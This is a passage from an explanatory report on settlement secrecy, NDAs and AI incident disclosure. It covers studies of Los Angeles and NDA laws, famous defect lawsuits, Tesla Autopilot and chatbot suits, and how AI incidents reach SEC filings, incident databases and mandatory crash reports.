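Engstrom and colleagues conclude that cases still settle without secrecy. Dockets don't record settlements, so they inferred this from how long cases lasted and from what lawyers told them. If most defendants had refused to settle, far more cases would have lasted a long time, and the data are hard to reconcile with a change of that size. A smaller decline in settlement is harder to rule out, because the comparison with other employment cases shows a statistically significant increase of five percentage points in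 the share of long cases.

The estimates of case length have other weaknesses. Covered cases were already getting longer during 2018 relative to both comparison groups, so the method's main assumption looks doubtful. The pandemic closed the courts in March 2020, in the middle of the 18-month period for many cases. The Act also applied to any settlement signed from January 2019, even in cases filed in 2018, so many of the "before" cases were under the new rule when they ended. This would make any effect on case length look smaller than it was.

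The researchers also interviewed 22 lawyers. Of the 15 who gave a clear answer about settlement amounts, only one, an employers' lawyer, thought the Act had reduced them, in perhaps 10 per cent of cases. Several victims' lawyers said that payments had risen, mostly for other reasons. The researchers had approached 87 lawyers, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical, but employers' lawyers mostly agreed with victims' lawyers.

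Defendants had plausible reasons to keep settling. A trial is even more public than an open settlement, and part of the story is already public once the complaint is filed. One company lawyer said that confidentiality was mainly meant to hide the amount, because each new claimant wants more than the last one got. The Act still allows the amount to be kept secret, so defendants in Los Angeles kept the part of secrecy they may have valued most. This makes the Act a weak test of *Hush money*, the economic model in which a ban on confidentiality usually leads to more trials.

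In seven of the interviews, the researchers found signs that some parties still signed secrecy clauses the Act forbids or tried to avoid the Act by choosing another state's law. A victim who doesn't know that such a clause is void may obey it. Lawyers said that victims who did know felt great relief at being free to talk about what had happened to them, a benefit that court dockets don't record.

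In contrast, Blair Bullock and Joni Hersch found that filings rose and settlement rates fell in New Mexico after the state restricted secret settlements of workplace discrimination and harassment claims. Engstrom and colleagues object that New Mexico is too small for a reliable estimate. One of the study's sources contained only 17 employment arbitrations from the state in more than four years. Another contained 51 federal employment cases for 2019, and the law may have covered few of them. New Mexico also lets the complainant choose secrecy, so a large effect would be surprising. The Los Angeles evidence is better, although it covers one county and a law with generous exceptions.

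### What workers disclosed

Employment contracts can bind people to secrecy before any dispute begins, as settlements do after one. A survey found that 57 per cent of American workers were under a non-disclosure agreement in 2017. Many agreements forbid criticising the employer as well as revealing trade secrets. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using such agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. These laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. California's law is separate from the STAND Act.

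Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, measured the new laws' effect on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers and rate them from one to five stars. They could not see which reviewers had signed an agreement, but they knew what share of workers had signed one in each of 15 industries, from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional services. If the agreements had been suppressing criticism, then criticism should have increased more after the laws passed in industries where more people had signed.

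The three states introduced other measures against harassment at the same time as the laws, such as new training, so simply comparing them with other states would have been misleading. Sockin and colleagues instead measured how much more reviews changed after the laws in industries with more agreements than in those with fewer, and compared that difference between the three states and elsewhere. This removes the effect of any other measure that influenced all industries in a state equally.

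Their main estimate, from 3.65 million reviews, was that ratings would fall by 0.27 stars more in an industry where everyone had signed an agreement than in one where nobody had. In an average industry, where about 60 per cent of workers had signed one, the fall would be 0.27 × 0.6, or 0.16 stars, which is about 5 per cent of the average rating of 3.48. The likelihood of a one-star review rose by 16 per cent.

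The journal *PNAS* published a later version of the study in 2026, with similar results. Ratings fell by about 6 per cent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". Few reviews mention harassment, so the absolute rise was small. The 22 per cent increase in the 2022 version meant about four more such reviews in every 1,000.

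There is no obvious reason why a law protecting people who speak up would make workplaces worse, so the lower ratings more likely reflect franker reviews. Reviewers also became about 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation. Complaints to the federal agencies for discrimination and workplace safety also rose. Ratings fell mainly among employers that already had low ones, so job seekers could more easily tell good employers from bad. In the economic models of secrecy, safe firms suffer because customers cannot tell them from unsafe ones.

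Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 per cent of the effects on ratings and on hidden details to news coverage of non-disclosure agreements around the time the laws passed. The Weinstein scandal had produced a similar drop in ratings more than a year earlier, but that drop did not last. A law that few employees hear about would probably have less effect.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that news about the affected companies also increased and became more negative after such laws, particularly on legal issues and social responsibility. Share prices reacted more strongly to the articles, so investors apparently learned something from them. The increase in coverage was concentrated among companies with many employees and a high media profile. Small AI developers might therefore attract little additional coverage even if their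 staff were free to talk.

These laws would give AI engineers only limited protection. California's law covers unlawful acts in the workplace, and New Jersey's covers only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. An engineer who thinks their company has released a dangerous but legal model could still break a non-disclosure agreement by revealing its test results.

### Did anyone become safer?

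There is some evidence that workplaces improved after states limited non-disclosure agreements. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' sites in 13 states that adopted limits between 2018 and 2020 with the same companies' sites elsewhere. After the laws, sites in the 13 states improved on measures that included injuries and safety violations, and employers there filled vacancies faster. The researchers think employers had more reason to fix bad conditions once job applicants could hear about them.

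The paper is an early draft, and its comparison between states does not separate the effects of the laws against secrecy from those of other measures adopted at the same time, such as harassment training. That training would not obviously prevent physical injuries, so this problem may be less serious for injuries than for other outcomes. The paper cites a study in which employers did not improve safety after workers posted safety complaints on Glassdoor.

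The laws may have harmed some of the people they were supposed to help. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that startups hired fewer women after states weakened non-disclosure agreements in harassment cases, apparently because the companies saw a greater legal risk. But the same companies promoted more women.

None of these studies measured whether products became safer. The laws they examined deal with conduct at work, and hardly anyone has used the Florida rule on public hazards against private settlements. Even a rule that people used often would be hard to evaluate by comparing states. If a lawsuit in Florida revealed a fault in a car and the manufacturer recalled it nationwide, drivers in Georgia would benefit as much as drivers in Florida. Comparing the two states would then show almost no effect, however many lives the disclosure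 saved. The same problem would arise with an AI model that people use in every state.

A better study would record, for each product, when the first victim made a claim, whether the claim ended secretly, when the public learned of the defect, and how many people the product injured between the first claim and the public's learning of the defect. Researchers could do this for products whose secret settlements later came to light, but they would miss products whose settlements are still secret.

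## Lawsuits in which secrecy hid a danger, and AI injury suits

For a few dangerous products, lawsuits supply most of the dates needed to trace events from the first secret settlement to when the defect became public. Critics of court secrecy often cite a hunting rifle, a tyre and a pickup truck.

### The Remington 700 rifle

Owners of the Model 700, a popular American hunting rifle, have long alleged that it can fire without anyone pulling the trigger. Bailey's *Court Secrecy Can Be Deadly And Needs to End* describes two cases from Montana. In the first, a rifle fired this way and hit a child, and the court sealed the entire file of the resulting case. A few years later, in 2000, another Model 700 killed nine-year-old Gus Barber. Bailey writes that Gus's father would have bought a different rifle if he had known of the risk. She works for Public Justice, a law firm that campaigns against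 court secrecy and later helped him unseal the earlier file.

The remedy took much longer. In 2017 a federal judge approved a settlement in which Remington, without admitting a defect, offered new triggers to the owners of millions of guns.

No regulator could have stepped in sooner, because Congress has barred the federal consumer safety agency from regulating guns. The danger was partly public, since a Texas jury had awarded about $17 million in 1994 to a man shot in the foot by his Model 700. But few people check out-of-state verdicts before buying a rifle. The Barbers might have heard about a case involving a local child through the news.

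### Firestone tyres

In the 1990s, the tread began to peel off some Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. Senator Herb Kohl said that accidents began in 1992 and that Firestone quietly settled dozens of lawsuits, most of them on secret terms. His account is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2008), the record of a hearing on a bill to limit court secrecy.

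Daniel Van Etten, a 19-year-old student, died in one of these accidents in 1997. *Secret settlements* (Gauthier, 2000) describes what happened when his family sued. Their lawyer, Rowe Brogdon, found dozens of similar suits, but the lawyers in those cases could not give him documents because they had signed confidential settlements. Firestone showed him its own documents only under a strict protective order. Once, a Firestone lawyer brought the papers, stood outside the room while Brogdon read them, then took them away. The family settled in September 1999, a week before the trial. They had to return every document, keep the terms secret and hand over the failed tyre.

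A Houston television station reported on the tyres in February 2000, and Firestone recalled 6.5 million of them in August. Kohl put the toll at more than 250 deaths and 800 injuries. In September, judges in Georgia and Florida unsealed documents from the Van Etten case and one other. The Florida judge let Firestone ask to keep individual documents secret if they contained real trade secrets. Firestone appealed against the Georgia order.

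The lawsuits were public, which is how Brogdon found them. In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm also sent a list of 21 tread failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, though NHTSA did not open an investigation until 2000. But secrecy hid Firestone's internal documents and its own count of claims, which would have shown how common the failures were. Congress responded in late 2000 with a law that makes vehicle and tyre manufacturers report injury claims to NHTSA, including those they settle secretly.

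### General Motors pickups

From 1973 to 1987, General Motors (GM) built its C/K pickups with fuel tanks outside the frame, where a side collision could rupture them. By 2000, it had settled 297 lawsuits over the trucks. We cannot tell from that figure how many of the settlements were secret or how many came before the danger was widely known.

Safety groups asked NHTSA for a recall in 1992. In October 1994 the transportation secretary announced an initial finding that the trucks were defective and linked the defect to about 150 deaths. Two months later the government dropped the case in return for about $51 million from GM for safety programmes, and GM never recalled the trucks.

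By then the settlements mainly hid what GM's engineers had known. Gauthier describes how the consumer group Public Citizen used the Texas rule on access to court records in the mid-1990s to obtain GM documents from a suit over a man's death in a fuel tank explosion. The group presented the court with testimony from an engineer who believed GM had kept safety information from him. The documents could help plaintiffs prove negligence, but owners did not need them to learn that the trucks might catch fire.

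### Were the dangers already public?

Arthur Miller's 1991 defence of court secrecy dismissed such stories as anecdotes and argued that the public or a regulator could often have learned of the danger elsewhere. He wrote to the 2007 hearing that his views had become stronger because electronic discovery now forces litigants to hand over far more private material. Robert Weiner, a defence lawyer, told the senators that every suit begins with a public complaint, which the plaintiff can send to the press.

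Miller's argument fits the pickups best, because the government had announced its finding about their fuel tanks 13 years before Kohl listed them among the dangers that secrecy had hidden. It partly fits Firestone, because NHTSA had a warning but not the company's claims data. It is weakest for the rifle, because buyers had no regulator to rely on and the court had closed the whole file.

Secrecy can also hide facts that no complaint would contain. Bailey told the hearing about a 17-year-old girl who sued Honda after a crash paralysed her. An expert witness destroyed evidence that she had been wearing her seat belt. The judge described this in a 36-page decision and ruled against Honda. The parties then settled on condition that he withdraw and seal the decision, which he did. Car companies kept using the same expert against other crash victims, who could not ask about the incident until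 Public Justice got the seal lifted.

Weiner's better argument is that Kohl's bill would have required a judge to decide early in a case, before anyone had tested the evidence, whether documents revealed a hazard. This is a real difficulty with publishing the documents, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator, which could investigate further before warning anyone.

### The limits of famous cases

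These cases are famous because people died and somebody later opened the files. Sealed files that contain nothing alarming rarely get written about, so the famous cases are not evidence of how often secrecy hides a danger. Even Brogdon thought the papers that Firestone's lawyer guarded "weren't that important".

Most of the accounts come from advocates and plaintiffs' lawyers, who sometimes get details wrong. Kohl put Firestone's recall in 1999, a year too early. Johnny Bradley, a Navy veteran, testified that his wife died in July 2002 when the tread came off a Cooper tyre on their Explorer, but Bailey's article dates the trip to 2004.

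It is also hard to know what would have happened without secrecy. Bradley believes his wife would be alive if courts had not let Cooper keep secret the documents from as many as 200 earlier lawsuits. He had chosen Cooper tyres because of the bad news about Firestone, and if he is right about the defect, evidence of a similar problem at Cooper was still under protective orders. But he also said that newspapers had reported some of Cooper's problems before the crash, so he might have missed a fuller report too.

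### Tesla's driver-assistance crashes

Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. After serious crashes, victims and their families have blamed the software or the way Tesla advertised it, and Tesla has blamed the drivers. According to Marquette Law School, Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. It has settled many other cases. Four suits over deaths show how much the public can learn in different circumstances.

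| Crash | End of the suit | Main public source on the crash |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 (Walter Huang, driver) | Settled in April 2024 | Federal accident investigation |
| Florida, 2019 (Naibel Benavides Leon, bystander) | $243 million verdict in August 2025 | Trial evidence |
| California, February 2023 (Genesis Mendoza Martinez, driver) | Settled by September 2026 | Court filings and rulings |
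| Arizona, 2023 (Johna Story, bystander) | Settled by July 2026 | NHTSA investigation and journalism |

In the Florida case, George McGee was using Autopilot when he looked away to pick up his phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes the long search for the car's record of what its cameras had detected. The car sent this record to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs retrieved the car's computer from the Florida police and hired a hacker, who found the record within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

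The jury watched a video made from the data. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, yet planned a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. At a steady 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second, these detections would have come roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Under either interpretation, an engineer at another company could learn from the video that a system can detect a person in its path and still keep going.

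The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

Tesla also admitted knowing of eight other accidents in which an inattentive driver had been using its automatic steering. The judge told jurors that these accidents could show only what Tesla knew, not that the cars were defective. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the accidents were too different from McGee's and had inflamed the jury.

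The jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which made its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel or reduce the verdict, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026) reported. They may succeed, since a Florida state court had earlier ruled out punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case, but the evidence would still be public.

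Angulo and the victim's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what Tesla had done. But Fortune (2025) reported that their lawyers had also offered to settle for $60 million, which Tesla refused. If Tesla had accepted, the case would not have gone to trial and no jury would have seen the video. Court filings would still have shown some of the dispute over the data, but probably not the hours of testimony about how Tesla handles crash records.

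In the Mendoza crash, as in the Florida one, a Tesla hit a stationary vehicle after its driver had turned on Autopilot. Mendoza's Tesla hit a fire truck at about 70 mph. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that the judge called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a trial, at which jurors would have considered Elon Musk's claims about the system. Tesla then settled on confidential terms. The public has the judge's rulings and knows that the driver had engaged Autopilot about 12 minutes before the crash. A trial might also have shown whether the car detected the fire truck, and when.

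### When an investigator has already published

Settlement hid less in the other two cases. Federal investigators had reported that Autopilot was on for nearly 19 minutes before Huang's car hit a highway barrier at 71 mph, as KEYT's *Tesla settles with Apple engineer's family* notes. After Story's death, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving. The agency found crashes in which the system did not detect that glare or dust was impairing its cameras until immediately before impact. Bloomberg journalists obtained videos of the Story crash through public-records requests. All this was public before Story's daughter settled, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

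In the Huang case, Tesla (2024) asked the judge to seal only the amount it had paid. It had to tell the court the figure because California's transport department, the other defendant, opposed a ruling that the settlement was made in good faith. Tesla argued that future claimants might treat the amount as evidence of liability.

Tesla was right that the amount would be poor evidence of a defect. A company that thought it had only a 10 per cent chance of losing a trial like the one in Florida would face an expected loss of 0.1 × $243 million, or $24.3 million, before legal fees. It could sensibly pay that much in secret to settle a claim it considered weak, even if it had no defect to hide.

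Tesla wanted to keep more than the amount secret, and two weeks later it asked for limits on the information released in the family's remaining case against the transport department. The family's lawyers replied that Tesla was not entitled to "any semblance of secrecy", according to Daily Journal's *Tesla fears trade secrets at risk in Caltrans litigation* (2024).

Future Tesla owners may find it harder to take safety claims to court. Chemello (2026), in *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print*, reports that Tesla's purchase terms keep these claims out of court unless the buyer opts out by letter within 30 days. All four suits in the table reached a court, so the headline is overstated. But bystanders have not signed the purchase terms, so cases like those of Benavides Leon and Story may become the main way evidence about Tesla's software comes out at trial.

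### Chatbot suits

The first prominent suits over chatbots and children ended without a trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported. ABC17 News counted five cases. The best-known plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life in February 2024. The Florida filing mentioned only a "mediated settlement in principle", according to Dawn, and none of the filings disclosed the terms, which still needed the judges' approval. Character.AI and the families' lawyers later issued a joint statement about working together on young people's safety.

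Families in these cases often start with better evidence than crash victims, because they may find the conversations on a child's phone and can quote them in the complaint. But they can't see the company's safety tests or its records of other children who had similar conversations. A trial could have made some of that public. Without one, other chatbot developers can read what the families alleged but not what Character.AI knew or which safeguards had failed.

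Plaintiffs are still filing suits against OpenAI. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and published the complaints. No court has yet tested the allegations in these cases.

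### Why plaintiffs agree to secrecy

Plaintiffs often have good reasons to accept secrecy, and some want it. In its motion in the Huang case, Tesla said the family also wanted to keep the settlement amount private, and mentioned the risks of identity theft and exploitation and the two children among the plaintiffs. The lawyer for Story's daughter said she was "happy to put this behind her".

Others accept secrecy because they need the money. Bailey told the Senate hearing that many plaintiffs first want to protect other people, then receive an offer that would cover their medical bills if they stay silent. Brogdon said a lawyer can sign a protective order and get the documents quickly, or spend years fighting over papers that may not help the client. He also doubted he could have persuaded the public alone, because Ford and Firestone would have told journalists why he was wrong.

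Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in one week of October 2026, and California followed in November. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private complaints from the same October week. The states can hold out for publication of OpenAI's records when a grieving family often cannot, because a state has no medical bills to pay and usually publishes its settlements.

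## How many AI incidents reach the public record

A lawsuit can reveal what one company kept secret about one product. To find out how many AI incidents stay secret, researchers would need a complete list to compare with the public one. Nobody has such a list, so they have compared partial records with each other. One team checked news reports against companies' filings to investors, and another checked news reports against the crash reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

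### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as prompt notices of certain major events. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked whether AI incidents that were already public appeared in these filings.

The researchers started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and looked for a listed American company that had developed or used each system. They attributed a subsidiary's incidents to the company that owned it at the time, so Waymo's robotaxi incidents counted as Alphabet's. This gave them 307 incidents at 21 companies. Most of the others involved private companies, individuals, or organisations that the researchers could not identify with confidence. Alphabet and Meta account for more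 than half of the 307.

The researchers then searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific statement they found.

| Most specific statement in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reports a related lawsuit or investigation but does not clearly identify the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Mentions the same kind of technology or harm as a general risk | 278 | 90.6% |
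| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Many of the general warnings had little to do with the incident. A filing qualified if it named either the kind of technology or harm involved, and only 84 of the 278 named both. If a robotaxi had injured a pedestrian, for example, a warning that self-driving cars could hurt people would match both, but a warning about injuries from another product would match only the harm. Researchers can collect such warnings using the search tool released with *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), but a long list of them would not show that a company reports its actual failures.

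Most of the incidents that companies disclosed had cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million charge related to restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. Companies made no specific disclosure about any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 errors by generative AI. They disclosed 2 of the 42 most severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least severe. With so few disclosures, the study could have detected an effect of severity on disclosure only if it was very large.

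### How far to trust the result

Chincholikar and Chawla pre-registered the study by writing down their sample, categories and main calculations before producing the final estimates. This makes it harder to try several definitions and publish the most striking result. They also stored a hash of the plan, a short code computed from its text that would no longer match if anyone edited it. But the hash does not show how much of the data they had already seen when they wrote the plan, and they decided only later to check whether warnings matched both the technology and the harm.

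A second coder independently classified the disclosures for 68 incidents and agreed with the first classification in 85 per cent of cases, but disagreed on all three incidents in the lawsuit category. After reviewing those three, the researchers moved one to the top category and left the other two unchanged. They therefore treat seven as the maximum number of disclosed incidents and five as the minimum. The researchers also checked whether they had linked incidents to the right companies, using 80 deliberately difficult cases. The coders agreed on 82.5 per cent of these, and none of the disagreements involved a disclosed incident.

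To check whether their searches had missed anything, the researchers also took 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and read all the relevant filings in full. They found no new disclosures. With a sample of 40, the searches could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7 per cent of such incidents. That would add roughly 20 disclosures to the seven, and companies would still have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

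None of this shows that a company broke the law. No general American rule required companies to report AI incidents in these years. American companies do have to tell investors about material events, which roughly means events that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. An injury that costs $5 million to settle may make no difference to the value of a company that earns $100 billion a year, even if it changes a family's life. Companies may also have discussed the incidents in press releases, blog posts or calls with investors, which the researchers did not search.

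The SEC already has a disclosure rule for material cyberattacks. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the SEC define material AI incidents in a similar way. That would help investors, but a wrongful arrest or a dangerous answer from a chatbot could still go unreported if it was too small to matter to the company's finances.

All 307 incidents were public before the study began, so it cannot show how many incidents companies kept secret. But companies rarely mentioned incidents in their securities filings even when newspapers had covered them, which suggests that filings are unlikely to reveal the incidents journalists missed.

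### Two catalogues built from the news

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. The database had collected 6,173 separate reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the organisation that runs it. It contained 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, and its incident numbering had reached 1697 by mid-September.

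The OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, if harm has occurred, or hazards, if it plausibly could occur. The models then repeat the process on the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common label.

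On 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July. The monitor had listed about 17,048 around 16 September, so its total grew by about 33 a day.

Many of those entries are not failures of an AI system. Of the eight dated 5 December, the monitor classed five as hazards. One was a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, and another was a fund that a cryptocurrency exchange set up to prepare for AI attacks on encryption. The previous day's list has two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed two years after an accident could therefore add a second entry.

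### What the news leaves out

Both catalogues miss incidents that no journalist or court document has described. The OECD calls the incidents reported in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". The unreported ones probably include most near misses inside companies, because a near miss has no victim to contact a reporter.

Harm spread thinly among many people is also hard to record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a recommendation system that reportedly showed more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. No single viewer could have noticed the pattern. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. The database's editors could have counted one incident for each family, but they recorded the scandal as a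 single incident.

Each entry in the database counts as one incident, but one incident can be far larger than another. Among the additions in mid-2026, one entry covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated system had reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a Florida couple whom scammers targeted with a fake picture of their missing puppy.

The editors' choices also affect the totals. The database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the latest batch includes the results of a deliberate search for older incidents in Kosovo. Judging by their titles, about 15 of the new entries are from Kosovo, which is more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter. Searches of Balkan news sources had also raised the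 February to April total, according to the AI Incident Database.

Some incidents enter the record years after they happen. The mid-2026 batch includes a June 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition. A chart of incidents by entry date would place that arrest five years late.

Journalists' interests also change. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some has declined over time relative to others. A problem might get fewer articles because it has become rarer or because it is now too familiar to be news.

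### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and how many of the failures anyone reports:

*reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported*.

Suppose that use of an AI system triples, its chance of failing on each use halves, and the share of failures that reach the news doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), although each use is half as dangerous. If journalists lost interest, the count could also fall while the danger grew.

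According to the OECD monitor's page, incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. This does not show that AI use has become safer, because the volume of AI news does not measure how much people use AI. A month with many product launches would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems whose use researchers can measure. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the cars' mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 reports.

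More worryingly, the two counts were barely correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months in news coverage made little difference.

Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into six phases, which range from no known incidents to frequent incidents that nobody has brought under control. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 per cent. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is

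*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*.

Here it equals (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The two coders who classified securities disclosures scored 0.73.

These figures call for some caution because the paper describes the overlap as 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The two sources also cover different incidents, since the database includes some outside California and the state's reports include collisions too minor to make the news. A better test would be to look for each reported collision in the news-based database and calculate what share of them it contains.

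The mileage figures show why the amount of use matters. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could be due to chance, so these data do not establish that the cars became safer. But someone with only the count would not have known there was a possible improvement to investigate.

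Nobody records how often people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After adjusting for this and for public interest in the subject, they dated the main increase in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The date is uncertain because a bookmark does not show how often somebody uses a tool or what they use it for.

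Journalists may still treat such catalogues as measurements. According to the paper, a post on the database's blog in early 2026 described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an "industrial scale".

### Compulsory reports on cars and medical devices

The United States has no central database of AI incidents (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025), but some industries have mandatory reporting that covers AI products. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required crash reports for both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes.

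NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

An outsider would need the written accounts of crashes and the software versions involved to compare companies. Suppose two companies each report 20 crashes. The first publishes its written accounts, which show that another driver hit a stationary robotaxi in 15 of the crashes. The second withholds its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether its cars caused two of its crashes or all 20. If it also withholds the software version, they cannot check whether an update stopped a particular kind of crash.

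Even complete reports would not rank companies fairly, because the federal order does not collect the miles each fleet has driven. Companies also learn about crashes in different ways, and one whose cars transmit data automatically may look more dangerous than one that waits for customers to complain, because it will know about more of its crashes.

Makers of AI medical devices have the same duty to report to the FDA as makers of surgical staplers. Alternative Summary Reporting kept many stapler reports from the public, but the FDA still received them, whereas an AI failure may never produce a report. A surgeon notices when a stapler jams, but software that overlooks a tumour gives no sign of the error. A doctor who finds the tumour months later may not think to check the software's output, and the manufacturer will then have nothing to report.

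Even when a patient is obviously injured, it may be unclear whether the AI contributed. Atherton's mid-2026 list includes an allegation that TruDi, an AI-enabled navigation system for surgeons, contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023. The case entered the database about three years later. An FDA report would not establish what caused the stroke either.

Some errors in medicine become public only because a patient speaks up. A September 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an Australian patient whose doctor used an AI tool to write up an appointment. The tool added a false statement that the patient took illegal drugs, and the patient told a national broadcaster about the error. Other patients may have similar errors in their records and not know it.

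### What companies admit in surveys

Executives will tell a pollster about incidents they have not announced publicly. In September 2026, a polling firm commissioned by IBM surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 staff in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Of those, 40 per cent said their organisation had changed its AI policies in response.

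About 2,600 of the 3,221 executives surveyed, or four fifths, reported a serious enough incident in a single year. That is more than the number of incidents the AI Incident Database has ever recorded worldwide. The comparison is rough because some of the executives may work for the same organisation, they may have counted events that the database's editors would reject, and nobody checked their answers. Even so, the gap suggests that many incidents that worry senior managers never become public.

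*75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey by BSI, the British standards body, in which three in four businesses said they had experienced an AI failure in the past year. Fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. A business without such a process may have no written record to disclose, even if it wants to.

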